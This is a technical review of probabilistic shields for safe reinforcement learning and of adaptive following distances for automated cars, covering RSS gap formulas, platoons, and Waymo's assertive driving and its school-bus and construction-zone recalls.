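*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more tolerant version, the *delta-shield*. For each action, it looks up the probability of an accident if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It permits the action if this probability, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, is no higher than the probability for the safest available action. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action carries a 2% risk, the shield permits any action with a risk of up to 4%. At δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it permits everything.

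The group tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where it checked ten steps ahead for collisions with ghosts. During 300 training games against one ghost, the agent won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. Against three ghosts, its win rate rose only from 1% to 7%, because the ghosts could encircle the player from more than ten steps away. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift that had to avoid other forklifts completed 16% of its runs without a shield and 71% with one covering the eight crossings nearest the exit.

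Jansen and colleagues also suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes. This margin is adaptive, but it loosens in response to stalled progress rather than a low risk estimate. The agent may well have stalled because every way forward is dangerous, in which case the shield becomes more permissive when the agent needs it most.

The tests show a large benefit from using a delta-shield instead of no shield, but they don't show that the shield keeps the total risk below any particular figure. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still make an accident highly probable.

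*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this happens. In everyday terms, an agent comes to two optional shortcuts and then a stretch of road it cannot avoid. Each of the three carries a 10% chance of an accident, and the limit for the whole trip is 20%. The total risk is 10% if the agent skips both shortcuts, 19% if it takes one, and 27.1%, which is over the limit, if it takes both.

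At the first shortcut, a delta-shield compares a 19% risk with the shortcut to a 10% risk without it. Both figures assume that the agent will skip the second shortcut. With δ at 0.5, the shield permits the first. At the second shortcut, the risk of the remaining trip is again 19% with the shortcut and 10% without, so the shield permits that one too, even though taking both breaks the limit.

An absolute threshold has the same weakness. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software tool that permits an action if its risk, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards, is below a threshold set by the user. If no action qualifies, the tool permits the least risky ones. With a 20% threshold, this rule would also allow both shortcuts. In the paper's own test, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 1% and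 0.1% both kept the number of falls small, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. This is good evidence that such thresholds help, but they limit the risk of each action, not the total risk of a crossing.

### Why a shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

A shield with memory can solve the problem in the shortcut example by recording whether the agent took the first shortcut and permitting the second only if the agent skipped the first. The right decision at the second shortcut depends on the agent's history, which neither the classical shield nor the delta-shield takes into account. Some training methods use a similar approach. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* mentions one that adds the remaining safety budget to the state the agent observes.

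But memory is not enough once chance can send the agent down different paths. Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state model. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a harmless button and a button that always causes an accident, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. An agent that would press the dangerous button in only one of the rooms, whichever it is, has a 50% risk, which is within the limit. An agent that would press it in both is certain to have an accident.

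Now the coin sends an agent to the left room, and the agent tries to press the dangerous button. The shield can observe this choice but not what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the button, it interferes with an agent that may have been within the limit. If it permits the button, it must block the dangerous button in the right room, since an agent that would press it in either room would otherwise exceed the limit. But that also blocks agents that would press only the right-hand button. So the shield either lets some agent exceed the limit or obstructs one that would have respected it.

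Heck and colleagues show that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model like this one in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. A maximally permissive shield never interferes with a policy that stays within the limit. At a limit of zero, where the designer tolerates no risk, the classical shield has both properties.

The theorem applies to shields that observe only the agent's history and current choice. A designer who could read the agent's complete policy could calculate its total risk in advance, but this is rarely practical for a neural network that is still learning, because its policy changes from one episode to the next.

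A shield cannot observe the paths the agent did not take, so it has to make assumptions about them. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic shield*, which assumes the safest possible behaviour everywhere else, and a *pessimistic shield*, which assumes the most dangerous. Suppose an agent in the shortcut example randomly takes the first shortcut half the time. If it behaves as safely as possible from then on, its total risk is 14.5%, so the optimistic shield permits the choice. If it always takes the second shortcut as well, its total risk is 23%, so the pessimistic shield blocks it.

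The pessimistic shield always keeps the total risk within the limit, while the optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that respects the limit. The optimistic shield would let this agent reach a total risk of 23%, because on each route it counts only the extra risk taken along that route, weighted by the probability of getting there. That comes to 8.6 percentage points on the route where the agent takes both shortcuts and 9 on the route where it takes only the second. Each is within the 10 points the limit allows above the unavoidable risk, but the two routes together add 13. In the group's experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted no more than the classical shield did, and the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

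### When a safe shield may change

Other shields fall between these extremes by fixing in advance how much risk the agent may take in each situation. In the example with two rooms, a shield can allow the dangerous button in the left room but never in the right, or the reverse. It can also split the allowance, letting the agent press the button up to 30% of the time on the left and up to 70% on the right, for a total risk of at most 50%. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated*, meaning that it is safe but permitting any further policy would break the limit. A model usually has many saturated shields, and each permits some safe policies that the others block.

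To build such a shield, the group starts from one that permits only the safest actions and goes through a record of what an agent tried to do. Each entry consists of a history and the choice the agent made after it. For each entry, a program calculates the highest risk that any agent could reach if the shield permitted this choice too. If that risk is within the limit, the program adds the permission to the shield; otherwise, it discards it. The order matters because a useless permission granted early can use up the risk allowance needed for a useful one later.

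The same method works while the agent is running. The *online shield* stays fixed during an episode and blocks any risky choice not yet approved. After the episode, the program checks the choices the agent proposed and approves those that fit within the limit, so the agent may make them from the next episode on. The shield becomes more permissive with experience, and every episode stays within the limit.

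Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield at every step, instead of waiting for the next episode, can destroy the guarantee even though every shield along the way is safe. Suppose the shield in the example with two rooms permits neither dangerous button yet. The coin sends the agent left, and the agent tries to press the dangerous button there. The program checks whether this one permission would keep the worst possible risk at 50%, finds that it would, and lets the agent press the button. If the coin had sent the agent right, the same check would have approved the right-hand button. The agent can therefore press a dangerous button in either room, and an accident is certain.

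This can't happen when the shield is updated between episodes. Once the shield permits the left-hand button, that permission is already in place when the next coin is tossed. Granting a request for the right-hand button would then raise the worst possible risk to 100%, so the program refuses it. A shield updated at every step instead uses the same risk allowance once on each path, after the toss has determined which path the agent is on.

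The result applies directly to adaptive margins, since many of them recompute the risk in every control cycle. It does not affect systems like ReSonAte, in which a high risk estimate stops the vehicle and a low one permits nothing extra. A shield of this kind always permits the safest actions, so withdrawing other permissions during an episode cannot raise the highest risk an agent can reach. Granting new permissions during an episode can raise that risk, even when each one passes a correct check of the total risk.

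### What the guarantee costs

The group compared these shields in simulations, including a power-management problem in which a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The shield must limit the probability of reaching a bad state. The *greedy* agent tries to serve requests and ignores safety. Each pair of figures gives this agent's risk and the share of its choices that the shield permitted.

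| Shield | Limit of 1% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% risk, all permitted | 47.9%, all | 47.9%, all |
| Classical | 0% risk, 77.1% permitted | 0%, 77.1% | 0%, 77.1% |
| Additive delta-shield | 47.9% risk, almost all permitted | 47.9%, almost all | 47.9%, almost all |
| Online | 1.0% risk, 79.0% permitted | 4.7%, 83.9% | 6.2%, 87.0% |

The delta-shield used here is an additive variant, which permits an action if it raises the risk by no more than a set amount. The original sets its limit as a multiple of the safest action's risk, so when that risk is zero, it blocks every risky action and behaves like the classical shield. The additive version made no difference to this agent's risk, presumably because few of the agent's choices raised the risk by much in any one step. With a 1% limit, the agent's actual risk was 48 times the limit.

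The online shield stayed within the risk limit, but under a 1% limit it permitted only about two percentage points more of the agent's choices than the classical shield did. The gain was much larger in a corridor with slippery cells beside a pit, where the classical shield permitted 2% of the greedy agent's choices, while the online shield permitted 20% under a 10% limit and 94% under a 20% limit. The additive delta-shield sometimes did better than the online shield. In one drone-delivery test with a 20% limit, it permitted 92% of the greedy agent's choices at a risk of 13.9%, while the online shield permitted 73%. In another such test, the risk under the delta-shield was 24%, which is above the limit. A step threshold can therefore work well, but its designer has to check the resulting risk for each agent and environment.

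These figures measure only how much freedom the agents gained, not how much more work they completed, which is what would justify the added risk. In all of these simulations, some policy had no risk, and the classical shield kept the agents to such policies. That shield therefore only slowed the agents down, whereas the shield that tolerates risk gives up some safety for performance, within a known limit.

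The limit also resets each episode, so small risks add up. At 1% per episode, the chance of at least one accident in 100 independent episodes is 63%. A designer therefore has to set the limit for the longest period that matters.

Memory and computing time are manageable at this scale. The online shield still checked at least 700 actions a second in a model with 1,859 states, and none of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes. In most of the simulations, 40,000 steps of recorded behaviour were enough to make the shield nearly as permissive as it would become. However, all the calculations use the exact probability of every outcome of every action, which Heck and colleagues assume the designer knows.

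### When the shield has to learn the risk

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The designer knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. While the agent learns its task, the system counts how often each outcome follows each action, estimates the probabilities from the counts, and now and then computes a new shield from the estimates.

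The simplest estimator gives a single figure, a *point estimate*, with no indication of how much evidence it is based on. In the version the group tested, an untried action that can either succeed or fail starts with an estimated 50% chance of failure. The estimate falls to 7.6% after 100 tries without a failure, and to 0.9% after 1,000.

An *interval estimate* gives a lower and an upper bound, which move closer together as data accumulate. The group tried two kinds. The first guarantees at least a 90% probability that all of the true values lie inside their intervals, but it needs a lot of data to become precise. The second has no such guarantee, but it narrows faster and gives new observations more weight when they contradict the current interval.

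A designer who uses an interval must also decide which end to use. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a *robust* shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield assumes 10% and permits it. The robust shield is more cautious, but it stops the agent from gathering the data that would show whether the true risk is 12% or 28%. It treats untried actions the same way as actions known to be dangerous.

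For this reason, the group lets the agent ignore the shield occasionally. In one step out of 20, the agent picks at random from all available actions, including those the shield would block. When the researchers limited these random choices to permitted actions, agents in two of the five test environments missed better routes. The agent is therefore never fully protected while it learns, and some of the data that eventually make the shield less strict come from unprotected steps. That is acceptable in a simulation, but it would be hard to defend for a car or a robot among people, where random actions would need a fixed minimum level of safety.

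The group repeated each experiment 100 times. By default, the shield was robust and changed every 1,000 episodes. It permitted an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualified, it permitted the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it. In most environments, these agents had about as many accidents during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

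The benefit was clearest in a simulation where an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The trained agent crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 3.9% with the learned shield, and 4.5% with a shield based on the true probabilities. But the learned shield also reduced the agent's average reward to 8.3, compared with 19.9 with the true probabilities and 30.4 with no shield.

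In a simulation of one aircraft avoiding another, the trained agent with the learned shield had an 8.3% risk, above the shield's 5% standard. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to how the agent gathers data. It finds an imperfect route early and flies it often, so the intervals along that route become narrow. Routes the agent has seldom tried keep wide intervals, and a robust shield uses the worst case within those intervals. It therefore rates the familiar route as safest and keeps the agent on it, even if a safer one exists. An optimistic shield, which lets the agent try other routes until there is evidence against them, can lead to a safer policy.

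This weakens the common advice to assume the worst when in doubt. The advice works if the agent has an alternative that is known to be safe, such as stopping. If every alternative has some risk, a robust estimate may just favour what the agent has done before.

Agents explored less when their shields used point estimates instead of interval estimates. In a simulation where an agent had to get past a predator to reach a goal, the agent with point estimates almost never left the area around its starting point. Agents with interval estimates reached the goal, but only along a few narrow paths. Agents with no shield or with the true probabilities explored more freely around their routes.

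More frequent updates did not reliably help. In the aircraft simulation, the trained agent's risk was 12.9% when the shield changed every 250 episodes and 7.0% when it changed every 2,000. In the gravity simulation, updating every 250 episodes reduced the risk to zero, but the agent's average reward was negative. With updates every 2,000 episodes, the reward rose to 12.9 and the risk to 8.2%. This problem differs from the one in Heck and colleagues' proof, because all of these updates took place between episodes. A new shield changes which actions the agent can take and therefore what it learns next, and a shield based on little data may guide it poorly.

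The length of the shield's lookahead mattered more. Near the gravity well, the trained agent crashed in 47% of episodes with a lookahead of 6 steps, 13% with 50 and 1.5% with 200. Another simulation offers two roads of 100 steps, one safe and the other more rewarding but dangerous. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and had a 40% risk, but with 100 steps it took the safe one. A longer lookahead makes the shield stricter, and the reward near the gravity well fell from 24.6 to 1.2 as the lookahead grew.

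The learned shield also leaves out the risk an agent has already taken, which Brorholt and colleagues accept to keep the calculation manageable. The 95% standard therefore applies separately at each step, so an agent can meet it repeatedly while its total risk exceeds 5%, as in the example of the two shortcuts. Better estimates would not fix this, because the agent in that example exceeds its limit even though every probability is known exactly.

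### Learned safety critics

An older approach doesn't use an explicit model. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network, called a *safety critic*, to predict the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. The critic first learns where failures do little harm, such as in a simulation or on a robot moving slowly. The agent then learns a new task while the critic blocks every action whose predicted risk is above a threshold.

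A critic trained on everything the agent had ever done would overestimate the danger of cautious actions, because the agent's reckless early policy had often made a mistake after them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of agents it was already restraining. In simulations of navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a robot hand, agents with a critic had substantially fewer incidents, such as falls and dropped objects, than those trained by earlier methods, and they learned new tasks faster.

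A critic of this kind has several weaknesses as a safeguard. It applies a threshold to each step, and the actions it permits will tend to be those whose risk it underestimates. The new task may also respond to actions differently from the practice setting, making the critic's earlier predictions wrong. The critic also gives distant failures less weight, which has much the same effect as a short lookahead in a shield. If it discounts by 10% per step, for example, a failure that is certain to happen 20 steps later counts as a 12% risk.

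Later researchers try to measure how uncertain the critics are. Li and Kooij train critics to predict a range of possible total costs instead of one average, and use cautious values from that range to judge the agent's behaviour. They also use the critics' uncertainty to guide where the agent explores, within a bound on the cost of exploring. In tests on speed limits, navigation and driving, their method controlled the cost of gathering data and was competitive with other methods on safety after training. Other researchers use adaptive conformal prediction to adjust a shield's threshold according to its recent errors. Brorholt and colleagues also cite work by Goodall and Belardinelli, who estimate an action's risk by simulating what could follow it in a learned model of the environment.

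These methods give up some of the certainty of a calculated shield, but they can handle problems for which nobody can compute one. Pranger and Könighofer say shields have had few applications in reinforcement learning so far because convenient software is lacking and building a model takes effort and expertise. Their tool makes shields easier to use, but it has to list every state of the model individually, so it only works for small state spaces. Jansen and colleagues reduced their model of Pac-Man from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as which dots the player has already eaten. They still had to compute the shield piece by piece, and only ten steps ahead.

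## What happens when a car shortens its following distance because risk looks low?

Following another car is simple enough that engineers can calculate a safe gap with a short formula, without listing every possible state. *Adaptive cruise control* already does this task in many cars. The driver chooses a speed, a radar or camera measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the system brakes or accelerates to hold a gap, usually a set number of seconds of travel. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a two-second gap is 60 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) observe in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that such rules of thumb may improve safety on average but can be too cautious in some conditions and too optimistic in others. Drivers may also pay less attention while the system is on, but physics determines how long the gap needs to be.

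### The gap that hard braking requires

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive a minimum gap from the laws of motion. It belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. A car that follows the rules should never cause an accident, although other drivers may still hit it. To avoid hitting the car in front, it must keep a gap of at least

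*v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*ₘᵢₙ) − *v*ₗ²/(2*b*ₘₐₓ)

Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*ₗ the speed of the leading car. The response time ρ is the delay before the rear car starts to brake, and *a* is the most it might accelerate during that delay. It then brakes at *b*ₘᵢₙ or harder, while the leading car brakes at no more than *b*ₘₐₓ. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the leading car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

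Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 m/s², *b*ₘᵢₙ is 4 m/s² and *b*ₘₐₓ is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 metres before it brakes and 124 metres while braking. The leading car stops in 56 metres, so the gap has to be about 83 metres.

This gap changes with the cars' speeds, but *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, separates changing quantities such as speed from static parameters. The gap is a fixed margin because the braking limits are static.

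Now suppose a live estimate indicates that the car ahead will brake at no more than 5 m/s². Its predicted stopping distance rises to 90 metres, and the required gap falls to about 49 metres. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², the gap is about 34 metres too short. The follower, braking at 4 m/s², hits the stationary car at 59 km/h.

A following car that can brake at 5.5 m/s² or more would still stop in time. The 83-metre gap is based on several pessimistic assumptions, so relaxing one of them leaves the margin provided by the others. A car that used live values for all of them would lose that margin.

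The formula also requires a limit on how hard the leading car could brake, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out the rear car cannot know exactly. An estimate based on traffic and driving style only predicts how hard the leading car will probably brake. A driver who has braked gently all morning will brake as hard as possible if a child runs into the road, so the prediction is least reliable in the emergency the gap is meant for.

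Even the 83-metre gap is a compromise. The follower would need 139 metres if it assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent normal traffic. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same point with a race car. If a self-driving car had to allow for the strongest braking on the road, it would have to leave enough room behind every car for a race car's brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ for wet, icy or snowy roads. Changing the values with road conditions would already be a limited kind of adaptive margin, because someone or something has to decide whether the road is icy.

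### Fitting the formula to the road

Koopman and colleagues work out how a car could make that decision. They divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry pavement or a steep icy hill, and calculate the worst-case gap for each. The car estimates which region it is in and keeps that region's gap. The table gives some of their results for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with braking as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity.

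| Weakest braking by the follower | Gap if the car ahead brakes at up to 0.6 *g* | Gap if the car ahead brakes at up to 1 *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 *g* | 317 m | 338 m |
| 0.3 *g* | 79 m | 100 m |
| 0.6 *g* | 19 m | 41 m |

These figures show why adaptive gaps are appealing, since nobody would keep 338 metres from the next car on a dry summer road. They also show that misjudging its own braking can leave a follower with a larger shortfall than misjudging the other car's. If it assumes the car ahead can brake at no more than 0.6 *g* when that car can reach 1 *g*, its gap is 21 metres too short. If it assumes that it can itself brake at 0.6 *g* when it can only manage 0.3 *g*, its gap is about 60 metres too short.

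Koopman and colleagues suggest that the following car occasionally test its own brakes, but a test on one stretch of road doesn't show how much grip there is on the next. In their example, the leading car brakes on a cleared track through snow while the following car, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. A weather report gives average conditions over a wide area, but it becomes safety-critical once a car relies on it to choose its following distance.

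Their proof holds within each region, so the only uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right one. They chose this over putting probability distributions directly into the formula, which could lose much of the benefit of having a proof. The scheme makes it clearer what the estimator has to determine, but a car that picks the wrong region still has no guarantee. They leave the full mathematics of switching between regions to later work, and they support the scheme with calculated gaps rather than driving trials.

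They propose introducing it cautiously. A vehicle could start with very restrictive limits nearly everywhere, such as a speed below 20 km/h, and engineers would add more permissive regions as they validated them. Several of their examples also use weak evidence only to tighten the margin. The car slows down when a ball rolls into the street, in case a child follows, and it treats a bridge in near-freezing weather as icy before any sensor detects ice.

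Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. If live estimates put the follower's braking at 6 m/s² and the leading car's at only 5, with the other values as in the first example, the formula gives a minimum gap of 8.1 metres. But the follower closes 9 metres before the speeds match, so the cars collide. The original proof assumes that the leading car brakes harder than the follower, as it does with the cautious values of 8 and 4, so the proof may not apply when the formula uses live estimates.

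A longer gap can also protect against events that the formula leaves out. Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, describes a car following another at the RSS distance when the one in front swerves around a broken-down lorry at the last moment. With the 83-metre gap, a follower that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 77 metres and just manages to stop. With the 49-metre gap, it hits the lorry at about 76 km/h. Wolf uses the case to argue for more live assessment, since a car that assessed the wider situation could have slowed down early. That is a good argument for letting an estimate lengthen the gap, but it doesn't support shortening the gap when the estimator has detected nothing wrong.

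### What the trials measured

Much of the research on live risk estimates for cars comes from Fraunhofer institutes and the nearby university in Kaiserslautern. *SINADRA* (2020), by Reich and Trapp, makes the same objection to worst-case design as Weiss and Trapp. Its estimator looks for causes that precede a change in behaviour, instead of extrapolating from how other cars are moving now. In CARLA, the simulator the ReSonAte group also used, a software version has estimated the risk that the car ahead will brake. This demonstrates that a car can compute such an estimate as it drives, but doesn't show that it can safely use the estimate to follow more closely.

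Grobelna, Zacchi and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Risk Management for Safely Automating Connected Driving Maneuvers*, come closer to testing the trade-off. Their cars coordinate a motorway overtake by radio, and the baseline uses static worst-case assumptions about how unreliable the messages are. Quantifying that uncertainty at runtime made the system more useful and, by the researchers' analysis, kept the risk acceptable. The result depends on the risk model being right. If the same model is used both to permit an overtake and to assess whether it was acceptable, the evaluation can't reveal an error in the model.

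Two Kaiserslautern dissertations use simulated motorway driving to study cars that assess risk at runtime. In Haupt's (2025) *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles*, engineers write safety rules in advance for a motorway pilot system, and the car applies them to the traffic around it. The system could infer a risk level from these rules in a set of simulated scenarios.

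In *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, Patel trains machine-learning models to rate risk for a car with adaptive cruise control. The tests include emergency braking by the car ahead at 18 and 27 m/s, cut-ins and cut-outs at 22 m/s, and unintended acceleration. Patel reports that the models accurately predict how severe a collision would be and how well the car could still avoid it.

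High accuracy in those predictions shows mainly that the models have learned the rules used to label the training data. Patel bases these fixed rules on the time to collision, the RSS distance and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash, and the models also receive these quantities as inputs. One of the rules also looks reversed as printed. It gives the worst rating when the RSS distance is below 10 metres and the mildest when it is at least 30 metres, although the formula requires a longer distance at higher speeds. The rule would therefore rate two cars travelling at 5 m/s as being in more danger than two at 30 m/s.

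*Risk Monitoring and Mitigation for Automated Vehicles* reports collisions from simulations that add a live risk monitor to a camera-based cruise control and run standard European car-to-car tests. In difficult edge scenarios, the original system avoided none of the collisions, and the version with the monitor avoided 47%. This is a large gain from using a risk estimate as an extra safeguard, but more than half of the collisions still happened, so the result would be a poor basis for relaxing other safeguards.

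None of these evaluations focuses on the case in the worked example, where a car shortens its gap because of a wrong risk estimate. Grobelna and colleagues include unreliable information, and Patel tests how often the ratings are correct, but a test of the adaptive margin would need to feed the car falsely low risk estimates and count the crashes. In *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, Adler of Fraunhofer acknowledges that it is still unclear how to assure that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks.

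A simulation with no crashes may also be weak evidence of safety. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which a simulated car followed another that braked on command. The follower used the default settings of a standard car-following model and never touched the leader, because those settings keep very large gaps. The main experiment therefore used followers ranging from timid to aggressive, and recorded the smallest gap as well as any contact in 4,200 braking events. A study that adds a live risk estimate to the default model could easily report zero collisions even if the estimate was poor.

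### Platoons

Vehicles in a platoon warn each other of braking by radio, so they can drive close together without guessing what the car ahead will do. If two vehicles have the same speed and equally good brakes, and the follower doesn't accelerate during its response time, the minimum safe gap under the RSS formula is speed multiplied by response time. At 30 m/s and a response time of 0.1 seconds, that is 3 metres.

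The gap then depends on the radio. If lost messages delay the follower's response by another half second, the follower needs a gap of 18 metres. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) simulates sudden braking with lost messages and calculates the smallest gap between any vehicles in the platoon during the manoeuvre. In the worst case, the late warnings cause a collision.

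Such a collision can be fairly mild, however. If both vehicles brake at 8 m/s², a delay of 0.6 seconds produces a speed difference of only 4.8 m/s, or 17 km/h. In the earlier example, the follower with a 49-metre gap hit a stationary car at 59 km/h. A shorter gap makes a collision more likely but leaves less time for a speed difference to build up, so a moderately shortened gap can lead to a worse impact than a very short one. This holds only if the follower's brakes match the leader's and nothing hits the two cars from behind.

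Some platoon designs vary the gap but keep the worst-case assumption about braking. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) lets the gap change while vehicles join a platoon, but counts a position as safe only if the follower could keep a minimum distance even if the vehicle ahead braked fully at that moment. It also derives conditions under which safety for one pair of vehicles extends to the whole platoon. The gap depends on measured positions and speeds, and a prediction that the vehicle ahead will brake gently cannot shorten it. In *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance*, Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann sort brief radio outages into states so that a platoon can keep operating through them and switch to a fail-safe state when it meets a hazard.

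### Do long gaps cause crashes?

The case for shorter gaps is much stronger if long gaps cause a lot of harm (*c* in the break-even condition). When another driver cuts in, the car must slow down to restore its gap, and the vehicles behind it have to brake too.

On paper, at least, a longer gap can lead to more braking when another car cuts in. Suppose a car 5 metres long, also travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), moves into the middle of the 83-metre gap. The follower then has 39 metres in front of it, and the basic RSS rule requires it to brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. That takes about 1.3 seconds and reduces its speed to 89 km/h. With the 49-metre gap, the same manoeuvre requires 0.8 seconds of braking and reduces the speed to 96 km/h. More drivers probably also cut in when the gap is longer.

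Much of this harm comes from the rule for restoring the gap. If the car slowed more gradually, the drivers behind would have more time to react, although the car would spend longer below the required distance. Designers could therefore reduce *c* without shortening the normal gap. RSS attributes a collision after a reckless cut-in to the driver who cut in, which may settle who is to blame but doesn't reduce the total harm.

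Tests of cut-ins are somewhat reassuring about the danger to the automated car itself. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 108 runs in which another vehicle cut in front of an automated one. The automated vehicle started braking within 0.1 seconds every time and never hit the other vehicle. The assessment, which graded behaviour from cautious to aggressive, rated three runs aggressive on the smallest gap. In two of those, the vehicles were already partly alongside each other at the start. Recovery took between 13.9 and 15.3 seconds, so if someone cut in every ten seconds, the car would not fully recover before the next cut-in. These results only cover contact with the vehicle cutting in. Hard braking is most likely to do damage behind the automated car, where a human driver would react much more slowly.

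Long gaps reduce a road's capacity. At 30 m/s, a lane of 5-metre cars carries at most about 1,225 cars an hour with 83-metre gaps and 1,985 with 49-metre gaps. But the time drivers lose does not increase *c* unless congestion causes crashes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic, and Koopman and colleagues expect very timid cars to annoy people. These are plausible judgements by engineers, but neither group counts the crashes caused by longer gaps. Wolf mentions evidence that people often drive in ways that safety models classify as unsafe, and that few accidents follow. This suggests that a very strict gap rarely prevents harm, so even a small *c* might outweigh its benefit. But without a measurement of *c*, the claim that shorter gaps would reduce total harm remains a hypothesis.

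### Driverless taxis that drive more assertively

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has made a related trade on public roads. Its cars were once known for extreme caution. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that Waymo has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told her that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive. For example, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery van will now cross a double yellow line to pass it, as a human driver would.

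Passengers and other road users noticed the change. One regular passenger said the cars sometimes get closer to other vehicles than a human driver would. A pedestrian described a Waymo that started to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. These accounts are useful evidence of what happens when an operator decides that its margins are too cautious, but they concern general driving style and don't show that Waymo shortens its following distance in response to a live risk estimate.

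According to Bindley, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, and its cars had covered 100 million miles without a driver. This is good evidence that the service as a whole has been much safer than human driving, but weak evidence about the assertive tuning, because the total includes years of cautious driving. Pooled results similarly made a loosened barrier look better than it was for Denney and Pai's taxiing aircraft.

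Fatal crashes are too rare to show whether a shorter following distance is more dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours, or per 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph. At that rate, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents in 100 million miles, too few to reveal a moderate change in risk. They also warn that any change to the planning software means starting the count again.

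Regulators have found several faults in how the cars recognise situations where a strict rule applies. The first involved school buses, which drivers in Texas must stop for when the bus displays its stop signals. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* says Waymo recalled software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. The cars' assertive driving attracted attention in the same months, but this doesn't establish that one change caused both. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

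The violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the US crash investigator NTSB, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The car had been right to stop, but the assistant's mistake overrode its caution. The protection provided by a rule to stop for school buses depends on how reliably the car and its remote assistants identify them.

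In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the corrected software was fully deployed. The fix was therefore incomplete, but it may still have reduced how often incidents happened, since the period after that date was about four times as long as the period between the faulty release and the fix.

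On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child outside a primary school in Santa Monica. The Verge (2026) reports that the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before the impact and that, according to the school district, the child had minor injuries. Experts told the outlet that this collision and the school-bus incidents were concerning given Waymo's plan to drive more assertively. The relevant question is whether a more cautious version would have approached the school more slowly, and we can't tell that from the speed at impact.

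Later recalls involved road closures. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the state did so because three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The state called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

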